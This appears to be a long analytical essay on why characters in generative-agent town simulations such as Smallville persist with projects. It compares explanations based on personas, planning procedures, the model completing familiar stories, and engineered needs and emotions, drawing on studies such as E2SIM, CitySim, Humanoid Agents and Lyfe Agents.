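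Both results can be right. A group of agents can cover the same range of activities while each agent becomes less distinctive, and the island comparison measured the range. That comparison also involved only five agents and changed the instructions at the same time as the persona.

A stricter test would remove every part of the description that could give the character an aim. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, uses a procedure that would suit this test. It replaces a character's profile with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and deletes the character's impressions of other people, but keeps the name, location and factual memories. The system then derives a new motivation and goal from what remains. In Smallville, this would mean removing Maria's crush and John's opinion of Sam from their descriptions, as well as the more obvious statements of current projects.

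Two other findings help show what kind of persona text matters. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had written a post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, so personas clearly affect what agents write. But an agent can sound like a sociology student without pursuing any research. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier work in which the story used to frame a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that held across stories came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. That fits Isabella's record, where "friendly" could lead to almost any action, while the current-state field names an event to hold.

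### What a description leaves open

Smallville ran for two days, short enough for the characters' initial projects to last. *E2SIM* (2026) continued a simulation of everyday life for 14 days beyond day 60, once with the full system and once without the component that creates new medium-term goals. On days 68 to 74, actors without that component had no active project in 30% of the slots counted, compared with 1% in the full system. Their existing goals kept them busy at first and then began to run out. *E2SIM* ran each version only once, but the delay suggests that written aims could explain characters' projects over two days in Smallville far better than over two months.

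Even over two days, a persona determines only part of a project. Alice prepared a written summary of her coding ideas by a tree in Victoria Park, but nothing in her starting text called for the summary or the location. Isabella's starting intention fixed the time of the party but not whom she would invite or who would help her decorate. According to Eddy's summary, he wants to spend more hours on his composition, but it doesn't specify which hours or what he will do in them.

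## The view that the planning procedure supplied the persistence

According to the planning view, characters stay with their projects because the software prompts the model for a schedule every morning, stores it, and has the character follow it unless something interrupts. Mentioning a musical composition in a persona isn't enough to make the character work on it at one o'clock. The character's apparent determination would then be a result of how the program runs.

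Park and colleagues themselves make the best-known argument for this view, using a character named Klaus. Without a plan, the model is given only his background and the time, and must choose what he should do at that moment. It has him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each answer makes sense on its own, because a student is likely to be eating lunch around noon. With a plan, he has one lunch at Hobbs Cafe while reading, works on his research paper in the library at 1:00 and takes a walk in the park at 3:00.

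The example is a slightly unfair test of the model, because the prompt contains nothing about the lunches Klaus has already eaten. A line recording the first meal might have prevented the second. The example shows that something has to connect one moment with the next, but a record of recent actions might work as well as a plan.

### Eddy Lin's Wednesday

Eddy's planning prompt combines a summary of his character with a list of what he did on Tuesday. The summary includes his wish to spend more hours on his composition, and the list runs from his morning routine at 7 am to getting ready for bed around 10 pm.

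The model continues this prompt with a seven-entry plan for Wednesday. Eddy gets up at 8:00, goes to classes at 10:00, works on his composition from 1:00 to 5:00, has dinner at 5:30, and finishes his assignments and goes to bed by 11:00. The software saves this plan in the memory stream and then splits it twice, a process called plan decomposition.

| Level of the plan | What it contains for the hour from 4 pm |
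|---|---|
| Day | Work on the composition, from 1 to 5 pm |
| Hour | Take a quick break, then review and polish the composition |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 4:00, a light snack; 4:05, a short walk; 4:50, tidy the workspace |

Every entry in a plan has a location, a starting time and a duration. One of Klaus's entries puts him at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes from 9 am, taking notes for his paper. The software writes a rough plan in the morning. Because plans often change, it works out the smallest actions only for the near future, shortly before the character needs them.

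None of the three small actions in the table involves music. Someone watching at 4:05 would see a young man taking a walk, and only the higher levels of the plan show that the walk is a break from composing. Decomposition therefore lets a project include breaks. Without the higher levels, a model choosing Eddy's next action after a snack and a walk would have less reason to return him to his desk.

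The plan adds little to Eddy's aim. His prompt already included the wish to spend more hours on his composition, and the afternoon entry restates it. The model added only the length of the session and the time of day.

### Why carrying on is the default

When John sees Eddy walking in the garden, the model is prompted for whether and how John should react, but not for whether his current activity is still worth doing. If the model's output is that he shouldn't react, John continues with his existing plan.

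This is the strongest support for the planning view. Eddy keeps composing until there is a reason to stop. He doesn't have to choose it again every ten minutes, as Klaus had to choose his next action every half hour. Aims that aren't in the schedule don't continue by default in this way, which may be why four characters who said they were interested in Isabella's party never turned up.

However, the protection lasts only until the next reaction, when the software rewrites the plan from that moment on. Park and colleagues suggest that replacing only the parts that need to change could be an improvement. In the system they ran, one conversation could lead the software to rewrite the rest of the day's plan, and an evening project continued only if the new version included it. The old plan was still in the memory stream, but like any other entry, it might not be retrieved.

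In Eddy's case, the interruption probably helped the project. John asked how the composition was coming along, and Eddy answered that his walks were giving him inspiration. The conversation gave both characters a fresh memory of the composition just before the software planned the rest of their evening.

### Getting a project through the night

The schedule ends at bedtime. The next morning the model writes a new one, and no step in the procedure copies unfinished entries into it. A project can carry over through the character summary, the summary of the previous day, or memories that the software retrieves. Eddy's character summary mentions his composition twice, so the project would have carried over to Wednesday even if he had done nothing about it on Tuesday.

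In an example from Park's lecture slides, a search of Isabella's memory stream returns entries about planning the party, ordering decorations and researching ideas. The slides then show a plan to decorate the café later that afternoon. The aim came from the memories, and the planner turned it into something to do at a particular time.

Smallville's two days contained only one night, so the simulation provides little evidence about persistence over longer periods. *E2SIM* simulated ten people for 60 days and gave each of them a set of "Stage Goals", such as submitting a paper. A goal stays active, with its progress recorded, while the actor does other things, and it closes only when there is evidence that the actor has met every condition for completing it. The software therefore keeps a project going from day to day, regardless of how well a summary is worded or whether a search happens to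 find it.

A separate step turns these goals into tasks that fit the time available. The researchers added it because, in early simulations, actors working directly from multi-day goals finished months of research in days. Long tasks also finished too quickly because the model tended to choose favourable outcomes, so the software now draws at random from several possible courses of events. In these trials, smaller tasks and occasional setbacks made projects last longer than they tended to when the model was left to itself.

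Once actors could no longer form new Stage Goals, new chains of related actions fell from an average of 8.7 actions to 2.0. One actor went from arranging cover for breaks to taking one break after another. The procedure for daily tasks still ran, but it had fewer long-term goals to draw on.

### People use schedules too

One reply to the planning view is that people also depend on timetables. If a student composes from one to five because it's on her calendar, nobody concludes that the composition isn't really her project. *From Narrative to Action* (Li, Ji and Liu, 2025) bases its simulation of city travel on the belief–desire–intention model, an older theory of artificial agents in which intentions are plans an agent has committed to. On that definition, storing a plan and following it by default is a large part of having an intention.

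The planning procedure also determines the form of a plan but not its content. It produced an afternoon of music for Eddy and an afternoon of sociology for Klaus. The planning view can therefore explain why Eddy was still working at three o'clock, but explaining what he was working on requires the persona or the memory stream.

The planning format does influence the content somewhat, though. Eddy's day runs from 8 am to 11 pm, so five to eight entries must average about two to three hours each to cover it. The model has to find something long for him to do in the afternoon, and the composition is the most prominent candidate in the prompt. A person can leave an afternoon unplanned, but Smallville's format leaves little room for that, so it favours activities that look like projects.

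### Planners that leave more open

Several later systems loosened this design. *CitySim* schedules an agent's obligations first, such as sleep and work, then adds meals, hygiene and errands, and leaves the remaining blocks of the day empty. When the agent reaches an empty block, the model proposes three activities, predicts how the agent would feel after each and picks the most satisfying. The agents also have long-term goals, which the model revises monthly or after a major event such as a change of job.

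An agent in *CitySim* therefore has to choose a hobby again each time a free block comes up. If it keeps returning to the same one, the schedule cannot explain why, because the schedule only left the time free. The explanation would be the agent's long-term goals, its habits or the needs that the hobby satisfies.

In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulate office workers who start with a day plan generated from their personas. Whenever an activity ends or something interrupts it, the software cuts the plan down to the time remaining and considers candidates for the next activity, giving equal weight to fit with the plan and fit with the immediate situation.

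In *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, agents keep adjusting their plans during the day. They sometimes leave the trip home out of the morning plan but usually correct this before the day ends. This shows that an agent can carry out something its original schedule did not contain. But going home is a very familiar activity, so it doesn't show that an unusual project would survive the same omission.

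Li and colleagues use one model call to write a first-person diary of the day, with motives and moods, and a second to convert the diary into a list of activities with times and types of place. After each activity, the software may prompt the model to choose between continuing with the plan and changing it. The probability of this prompt is 0.3 for factory workers, 0.5 for students and 0.7 for business owners.

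The researchers chose these numbers and so decided how often each agent would get a chance to abandon its plan, which makes the planning view literally true of one part of the system. If a day has six moments when an agent might reconsider, and each draw is independent, a factory worker has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of getting through the day without reconsidering, and a business owner has less than a 0.1% chance (0.3⁶).

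### Running agents without the planner

Park and colleagues never ran Smallville without its planner, so evidence about the planner's effect on persistence has to come from later systems. Some studies changed the planner during the run, but they mostly measured realism and did not follow individual projects.

In *CitySim*, removing the recursive planner lowered GPT-4o's rating of the human-likeness of daily activities from 4.37 to 3.72 on a five-point scale. Removing personas or needs lowered it slightly more, to 3.60 and 3.55 respectively. The planner mattered, but it was not the most important component even for daily activities, where one would expect its largest effect.

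Li and colleagues compared their agents' days with real travel diaries from Guangzhou. The mismatch in the table measures how much the order of the agents' activities differed from the diaries, with 0 meaning no difference. The overall score combines the mismatch with three measures of travel, and higher is better.

| Version | Mismatch in order of activities | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Random plan | 0.531 | 0.552 |
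| Plan written directly by the model | 0.466 | 0.643 |
| Plan from a diary, never reconsidered | 0.475 | 0.668 |
| Plan from a diary, sometimes reconsidered | 0.431 | 0.672 |

Replacing a sensible plan with a random one lowered the overall score far more than preventing agents from revising their plans did. Agents that rigidly followed a morning plan did almost as well as the full system, which suggests that the plan already contained much of the order in their days. But an agent can match the travel habits of Guangzhou without having a project.

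Removing a planner can also increase activity. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, gave two groups of agents the same level of social need but only one group a planning module. Social visits made up 12.3% of trips with the module and 23.3% without it, compared with 15.4% in real data from New York. The agents without the module also travelled further, a median of 8.06 km against 3.44 km.

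"Planning" in that study means listing possible actions and scoring each for appeal, social approval and feasibility, not writing a timetable, so the result applies only loosely to Smallville. Still, it somewhat supports the possibility that more guests would have come to Isabella's party if the software had made them weigh fewer alternatives.

The comparison closest to Klaus's three lunches comes from *E2SIM*, which used a much newer model, gpt-5.6-luna. In the simplest alternative to the full system, the model received the whole scenario and everything that had happened so far, including the kind of record that Klaus's prompt lacked, and wrote the next day's actions for all ten people. Even so, 73.5% of the decisions the evaluators could judge were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 22.3% in the full system. Adding instructions aimed at the observed errors reduced the 73.5%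 only to 62.8%.

The characters in the simple version did not abandon what they were doing. An automatic analysis grouped 2,298 of their 3,600 actions into 25 threads, about 92 actions per thread, and the longest thread had 239. In the full system, it grouped 1,276 actions into 84 threads, about 15 per thread. The researchers ran each version only once, and the two versions differ in much more than planning. Still, if models dropped their projects whenever a planner was missing, one would expect the opposite pattern. The model persisted but did not progress to a next step, the same fault that appears on a small scale in Klaus's repeated lunches.

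Without a written plan, a model can sometimes supply the next step from what it has learned about what usually comes next. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined agents that repair software, a job with a standard order: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, write a patch and check that it works. Agents followed much of this order even without a plan, probably because of how developers had trained the underlying models. Some kept checking their patches after the researchers had deleted that phase from the plan.

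## The view that the model is completing a familiar story

Training may explain Smallville's party in the same way that it may explain the coding agents' unplanned checks. In stories set in small towns, a café owner who decides to hold a party then invites people and puts up decorations. A model that continues the text as such stories usually go could therefore write a coherent account of a party without any character having a lasting aim.

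### Simulators and role play

In the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares the resulting model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though they govern animals that do. Janus argues that the model is likewise a "simulator" with no preference about how the story goes, while the characters it writes are "simulacra" that can behave as if they had goals. The model would just as readily write a character with the opposite goals, or have a character's plan fail because that fits the story. A character can also disappear when the scene changes.

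*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. Novels, screenplays and biographies in the training text supply stock characters and plots, so a prompt that suggests a love triangle will lead the model to play the rejected lover. The paper uses the game of 20 questions to show how little may lie behind a role. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well.

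*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the people who wrote the training text. Each of them had beliefs and goals, but they disagreed, so the model as a whole has no single set of beliefs. It has to infer from the opening of a document what sort of person wrote it, and continue it as that person would. If a document opens by promising evidence that rutabagas are sentient, for example, the model should continue it as the work of someone with other unusual opinions.

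On this account, Isabella's commitment to her party resembles the object in 20 questions. Each time the model writes for her, it produces what a woman planning a party would do next, and someone who watches her actions in sequence sees determination.

### From one sentence to a party

A model builds a text word by word, so the probability of any continuation is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

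The probability of each token depends on the prompt, so adding one sentence to the prompt can change the odds of everything after it. For example, if the prompt for Isabella's schedule on 13 February says that she is planning a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, buying supplies and decorating become likely entries. If the same sentence is in the prompt for her chat with a customer, an invitation becomes likely, and so does a request for help if the customer is a close friend. For Maria's date with Klaus to become likely, the prompt must also include a sentence about her crush on him.

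Isabella can be likely to invite someone over several conversations even if the chance in each one is fairly low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes an invitation in 30% of her conversations when the sentence is in the prompt and in 1% when it isn't. Over ten conversations, the chance of at least one invitation is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, with the sentence and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, without it. Isabella doesn't have to hold on to the aim between conversations, as long as the software keeps putting the sentence in the prompt.

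The comparison with a story is limited because Smallville has no author who can bring Klaus to the café at five to serve the plot. Some later simulations add a narrator that decides what happens, but each prompt in Smallville contains one character's summary and memories, and the model writes only that character's next line, action or day. So if the model is completing a familiar story, it does so in fragments, and something else has to make them fit together.

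### General knowledge in the plot

Knowledge from training did get into what Smallville's characters said. In an interview, Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *The Wealth of Nations*, though he only shares a name with the 18th-century author. Isabella invented an upcoming announcement by Sam.

Isabella's mistake is better evidence for the story view than Yuriko's, which was a misplaced fact. Isabella added a plausible next scene, since candidates in stories do make announcements. She mentioned the announcement to an interviewer after the run had ended. If she had mentioned it to a customer during the run, the software would have stored it in the customer's memory stream as news, and other characters could have come to remember it and plan around it.

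General knowledge also affected what characters did during the run. Smallville's college dorm has a bathroom for one person, but some characters walked in while another was using it. Park and colleagues attributed this to the model treating the room as a typical dorm bathroom, which holds several people.

They also report that characters rarely made up whole events. More often, a character admitted not remembering something or added a detail to something that had happened. These errors show that the model fills gaps with typical material, but not that it wrote the main events that way.

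### Predictions that separate the story view from the memory view

The two views are hard to tell apart because a memory can affect the model only by becoming part of the prompt. But they imply different results when someone changes the simulation.

| Change | If the model completes familiar stories | If memories drive the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Run the town again | Much the same events, with the same typical steps | Events vary with who met whom |
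| Give the characters different memories | Similar projects | Different projects |
| Delete the memory of an arrangement | The project continues in a typical form | The project stops or loses that detail |
| Plant a memory that contradicts the usual story | Behaviour returns to the usual story | Behaviour follows the memory |

Planting a contradictory memory would probably be the most informative of these changes. Suppose Isabella's invitations said the party was in the pharmacy at five in the morning. Guests who went there at that hour would be acting on their memories, whereas guests who came to the café that evening would be acting out a typical Valentine's Day. The swine flu experiment was less informative because its result fits both views. Isabella's memory of the news led her to postpone the party, as the memory view predicts, but people in stories about epidemics also postpone parties.

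There is little evidence on what happens when a character's memories are deleted. Park and colleagues removed memories only for interviews. The animator Abigail Chen described Rajiv Patel as enthusiastic about projects involving poetry and artwork when she had her memories, but denied knowing him when she didn't. A model that was only telling a story could easily have made up an acquaintance for her, so this suggests that what characters say about particular people depends on memory. It doesn't show whether a character would continue a project after losing the memories behind it.

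The memory-swap experiment, in which memories mattered about as much as personas, is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the story view.

### How much model-written plots resemble each other

Several studies are relevant to the prediction that runs will resemble each other, though they examined written stories rather than simulated towns. The stories most like Smallville are those in Rettberg and Wigers (2025), *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, using a prompt that specified only the nationality and a length of 1,500 words. They found the same plot for nearly every country. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds a mild problem there, and solves it by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. In one story for Ghana, the protagonist holds a festival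 and teaches the village its traditional dances.

A model with this habit needs little prompting to write a party at a small-town café. Still, the only gathering Park and colleagues describe taking place in Smallville is the one they seeded. If the setting alone were enough, some of the other 24 characters would probably have organised gatherings of their own. Two days may have been too short for that, and a prompt for one character's day is less likely to produce a complete plot than a request for a whole story.

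Romance was almost absent from the 11,800 stories, which suggests that Maria's date came more from the crush the designers wrote into her description than from the model's default plot.

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of the opening of a Franz Kafka short story, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled this ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

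To measure such repetition, the researchers cut a story off at successive points and had a model write 20 new continuations from each. For every later segment i of the original, they recorded the share p of continuations from cut-off point j that contained a similar plot element. They combined the shares into a score for uniqueness:

SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ, with λ = 0.9

The weights λʲ make early repetition count more, because a plot element that the model can produce from the first few lines is especially predictable. A segment repeated in half the continuations at every point would score 0.69. The twist at the end of one human-written story scored 13.82.

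Across 100 story prompts, human-written stories scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 or Meta's LLaMA-3. The two models' stories also resembled each other. When the researchers scored LLaMA-3's stories against continuations by GPT-4, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, compared with a gap of more than 6 between LLaMA-3 and human writers. Giving a model more of a model-written story made its continuations repeat the original more often. A long, detailed prompt like Smallville's may therefore narrow what the model writes next.

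More recent models have the same problem. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%. "Mayor" was also among the 11. They report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

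Readers can miss this sameness when they see one story at a time. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes generated stories as structurally flat and uniformly positive, but also cites a study in which GPT-4's stories matched highly rated human ones for authenticity, empathy and emotional engagement. Likewise, a single published run of a simulated town is weak evidence of inventiveness, because its sameness may only show when the town is run many times.

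### Simulations that reproduce textbook results

A related worry is that if the training text describes a social experiment and its outcome, a group of simulated people may reproduce the outcome without going through the process that produces it in real groups.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, discuss a guessing game in which players choose a number up to 100 and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average. People's choices cluster at 33, 50 and 66. GPT-4's choices had the same peaks, but it chose the numbers between them much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues describe the model as acting as an "average persona" that reproduces typical behaviour and leaves out much of the variation. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed explicitly checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that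 did found less variation than among people.

In the naming game, pairs of agents earn a reward for choosing the same word, and a population can settle on one word without anyone coordinating it. Researchers who ran the game with language models described the shared word as an emergent convention. Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the result looks the same whether the agents developed a convention or the model drew on what it had learned about such games.

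The experimenters argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model can recognise a game and still respond to the prompt in front of it. They also point out that the strength and direction of the group's bias towards particular words differed between models, and that models in cooperation games sometimes behave unlike the people in published experiments. Departures from published results are good evidence against simple recall, but differences between models are weaker evidence because each model could have habits from its own training.

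### What a prediction can require

Andreas gives a reason to think that completing a story and having an aim may be compatible, though the story view is often stated as if they were alternatives. To predict what a character will do, a model may have to represent what the character wants, and that representation can then affect the text.

Andreas illustrates the idea with a small network trained on 10,000 artificial documents. Some of the imaginary authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, including the contradictions. No document named its author's type, but a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote as that type 89% of the time. He also describes an experiment on larger models in which researchers edited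 the internal representation of a beaker from full to empty. After the edit, the model never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

These experiments concern beliefs and simple facts rather than projects lasting several days, and Andreas stresses that models represent such things only partially. But the experiments show that a model can complete a text using an internal representation of its author. The model may well represent Isabella's aim while it is writing one of her invitations.

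That representation does not carry over to the next request. Andreas notes that language models lack, among other things, a way to form new long-term memories, which Smallville's memory stream supplies. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could stick to one object in 20 questions if it wrote the object down in a hidden monologue. Isabella's party is written in her memory stream, so if someone regenerated her answer about it a hundred times with that memory in the prompt, she should nearly always give 5 to 7 pm at Hobbs Cafe. If her memories don't say whom she will invite next, her answer to that question could change every time.

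The written record also explains how the fragments fit together. A typical Valentine's Day story might suggest a café and an evening, but not Hobbs Cafe, five o'clock or Klaus Mueller. The model wrote each guest's day from separate prompts, so the guests could meet only because their memories contained the same details. The model's general knowledge can account for the kinds of steps the characters took, such as inviting and decorating, but the memory stream is needed to explain how five guests came to the same room at the same hour.

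### What training as an assistant changes

Shanahan and colleagues restrict their argument to base models, which have learned only to predict text, but Smallville used gpt-3.5-turbo, which was not a base model. The difference matters for janus's claim that the model has no stake in the outcome, because that claim relies on prediction training never rewarding a model for the effects of its own text. Reinforcement learning, a common part of later training, does reward some outputs over others.

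Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, argues that such models are still simulators, but that training has fixed them in one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. The Smallville characters' readiness to agree with one another gives this some support, since it looks like the assistant's manners carrying over into their roles.

Later training also seems to change which stories are familiar to a model. Hamilton and Mimno compared the generated stories with novels and with the published training data of the model OLMo 3. The table gives occurrences per million words.

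| Word | Generated stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in OLMo's web data | Stories in OLMo's later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The rates in all these sources are far below the models' own. Even in OLMo's later training data, fewer than 4% of the stories overall contained any of the 11 common words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% in the data that taught it which of two answers people prefer, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training steers models towards the safest stories they have seen, away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they did not test this.

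The plots that models repeat may be ones that later training favoured, even though human writers seldom use them. The usual story view, that the model reproduces the most common plots in its training text, therefore needs correcting. If later training does favour certain plots, switching a simulated town to a newer model could change the projects its characters come up with on their own, even if they start with the same memories.

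## The view that initiative requires engineered needs and emotions

A language model writes nothing until software sends it a prompt. According to the drive view, an agent with a memory, a persona and a schedule can carry out plans and respond to events, but nothing inside it gives it a reason to start something at one moment rather than another. A person who skipped breakfast looks for food without being told to. For an agent to do the same, a designer has to build in a drive such as hunger.

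Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, argue that Smallville's characters had only apparent goals, which the language model inferred from their memories, with no lasting motivational state behind them. They also say the belief–desire–intention model doesn't explain where desires come from or why they grow stronger and weaker. In their own design, each need has a target level, and the urge to act grows as the need moves further from it. Altera, a company that ran large groups of agents in Minecraft, also lists a lack of innate drives among its agents' limitations.

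The argument is slightly too strong for Smallville, where the planner required five to eight activities every morning, so the characters always had something to do. But drives, unlike a schedule, can explain why a character would abandon its plans at 3 pm and take a nap when nothing around it has changed.

### From The Sims to the prompt

The idea is older than language models. In The Sims (2000), each character has meters for needs such as hunger, energy, hygiene and fun. The meters fall over time, and a character without orders from the player looks for something, such as a fridge or a bed, that will refill a low meter. Smallville looks like The Sims, but Park and colleagues did not give its characters need meters.

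Later researchers added them. *CitySim* keeps four scores between 0 and 1, for hunger, energy, safety and social connection, and lowers each at its own rate:

new score = max(0, old score − decay rate × time passed)

When a need's score falls to its threshold, the need can interrupt the agent's current plan. The software stores the most pressing need as plain text in the agent's persona, ranking food above safety, safety above rest, and rest above company. After an activity, the model rates how well the activity satisfied the agent's needs and updates the scores.

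This example uses invented numbers and leaves out safety. Fullness falls by 0.15 an hour, energy by 0.05 and company by 0.10. A meal restores 0.60 and a conversation 0.40. The threshold for every need is 0.30.

| Time | Fullness | Energy | Company | Need in the prompt | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | None | Works as planned |
| 10:00 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.40 | None | Works as planned |
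| 11:00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Company | Phones a friend |
| 12:00 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.60 | None | Works as planned |
| 13:00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Food | Has lunch |
| 14:00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | None | Works as planned |

The call at 11:00 happened because a number had reached 0.30, not because anyone had contacted this character or a friend had walked past. Smallville's software could not trigger an action this way.

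A conversation adds 0.40 to the meter and each hour removes 0.10, so the character will look for company every four hours, at 11:00, 15:00 and 19:00. Each conversation returns the meter to where it was before. A project has to get further with each session, but nothing in the update rule records progress.

### Needs, emotions and closeness in Humanoid Agents

*Humanoid Agents* added drives to the Smallville design in 2023, on the grounds that people rarely plan a day in advance and then carry it out meticulously. Its characters have five needs scored from 0 to 10, with energy starting at 10 and the others at 5. Each character also has one of seven emotions, initially neutral, and a closeness score for each relationship.

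A need counts as unmet at 3 or below, and the software turns the number into words. A fullness of 3 becomes "slightly hungry", 2 "hungry", 1 "very hungry" and 0 "extremely hungry". The software gives the model this description with the rest of the day's plan and prompts it to decide whether the plan should change. If the plan should change, the model describes the change in one sentence and then rewrites the plan. After each activity, the model answers a yes-or-no question for each need, such as whether the activity involved eating food, and a yes adds one point to that need.

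The researchers simulated eight characters: John and Eddy Lin from Smallville, and six from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. To test each need, they set it to zero at the start of a day and compared the time a character spent satisfying it with the time spent on a normal day. The last column of the table shows how closely the model agreed with human annotators about which activities satisfied a need, where 1 is perfect agreement.

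| Need | Expected fall over five hours | Change in time spent when starting at zero | Match with annotators (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | +156% | 0.69 |
| Energy | 5 | +56% | 0.86 |
| Fullness | 1 | +35% | 0.97 |
| Social | 4 | +12% | 0.74 |
| Fun | 4 | −9% | 0.66 |

The largest effect is for health, one of the needs the model classified least accurately. It classified 34% of activities as improving a character's health, while the annotators counted 4.9%. For example, it classified John's handling of medication for his customers as looking after his own health. If the same classifications were used to measure time, some of the 156% may be ordinary work at the pharmacy.

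A simpler explanation for the low figures for fun and company is that a shortage in the morning soon disappeared, because on a normal day the characters already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on something enjoyable and almost nine on social activity.

The comparison was between two starting points in the same software, not between characters with and without needs. It shows that a model often changes a character's plan after reading that the character is extremely tired, as one would expect from a model trained to follow prompts. *CitySim* later compared *Humanoid Agents* with the original Smallville design, using agents modelled on survey respondents to predict the respondents' well-being. *Humanoid Agents* had an F1 score of 0.22 and the Smallville design 0.19, each with a spread of 0.03, so needs and emotions made little visible difference on that measure.

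Emotions were harder to test because they changed quickly. A character who woke up sad could be neutral after washing, so the researchers froze each emotion for a whole day. Angry characters spent 3.75 more hours than usual on activities that expressed anger, such as going for a run to release it. Sadness and fear each added 2.5 hours.

Characters fixed in a happy mood did slightly fewer things that expressed happiness. When happy, Joey, an actor in *Friends*, practised his acting more, and Sheldon, a physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*, spent more time on research. These activities were the closest things to projects in the experiment, and they came from the characters' descriptions, not from their mood. The needs mainly produced interruptions such as naps and snacks.

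Closeness between characters affected their conversations more than their activities. It rose by a point after a conversation the character enjoyed and fell by a point after one the character didn't. In the Lin family, conversations averaged 5.4 turns when the two characters were distant, 7.25 when they were rather close and 6.0 when they were very close.

### Written goals in Lyfe Agents

In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) also tried to make agents as self-driven as animals, but without numerical needs or emotions. Each agent has a goal written in plain language, such as a doctor's wish to diagnose and treat the people nearby. A controller reads the goal and picks a general activity, such as talking, and a smaller subgoal. The agent keeps to that activity until a timer runs out or the conversation becomes repetitive. The prompts also include a running summary of recent events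 that favours anything new or relevant to the goal.

The main test was a murder mystery in a small Japanese town. After 15 minutes of conversation among nine agents, the police officer named the right suspect more than 60% of the time. Removing the running summary or simplifying the memory system sharply lowered the success rate. Removing the rule that kept agents to one activity did not improve the success rate, but it shortened the average stretch of talking from 70 seconds to 24.

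Kaiya and colleagues describe the agents as collaborating spontaneously to solve the crime. But the hotel manager's goal was to investigate the murder, and the librarian's was to find out who did it. The chef had seen Francesco with a bloody knife and began with the goal of telling others what he saw. In a harder version, the chef had only seen Francesco leave the hotel in a hurry, and the officer was right just a third of the time.

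A second scenario, a school activity fair, separates supplied aims from acquired ones more clearly. Two students started with seeded goals of founding a club, one for anime and one for soccer. Yi knew little about anime but had a crush on a boy who liked it, and she chose the anime club in about 60% of interviews after the simulation. Her best friend Fatima, whose memories mentioned neither club, chose the anime club in 56%. Both girls acquired a new preference through conversation and relationships, without any need meter.

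*Lyfe Agents* therefore supports the weaker claim that agents pursue an aim more steadily when the software keeps presenting it to the model, which the planning view also predicts. It provides no evidence for the drive view's claim that a numerical need has to supply the aim.

### Eleven desires in a locked house

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy*, built D2A (Desire-driven Autonomous Agent) and tested it in Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a model-driven narrator determines the result of each action. Their character, Alice, spends the morning in a house with four well-stocked rooms and a locked front door.

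Alice has 11 desires, each scored from 0 to 10. Six are physical: hunger, thirst, sleepiness, cleanliness, comfort and health. The others are safety, social connection, joy, passion (meaning diligence) and spiritual satisfaction. Her personality determines the target for a desire and how fast its score declines. If Alice is extremely sociable, her target for social connection is 9, and she has a two-in-three chance of losing a point in each 20-minute step. If she is only slightly sociable, the target is 7 and the chance is one in six.

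At each step, the model turns the scores into descriptions, because language models often handle raw numbers badly. It then proposes three activities, predicts how each would change Alice's desires, and picks the best. The narrator describes the result, and the model updates the scores.

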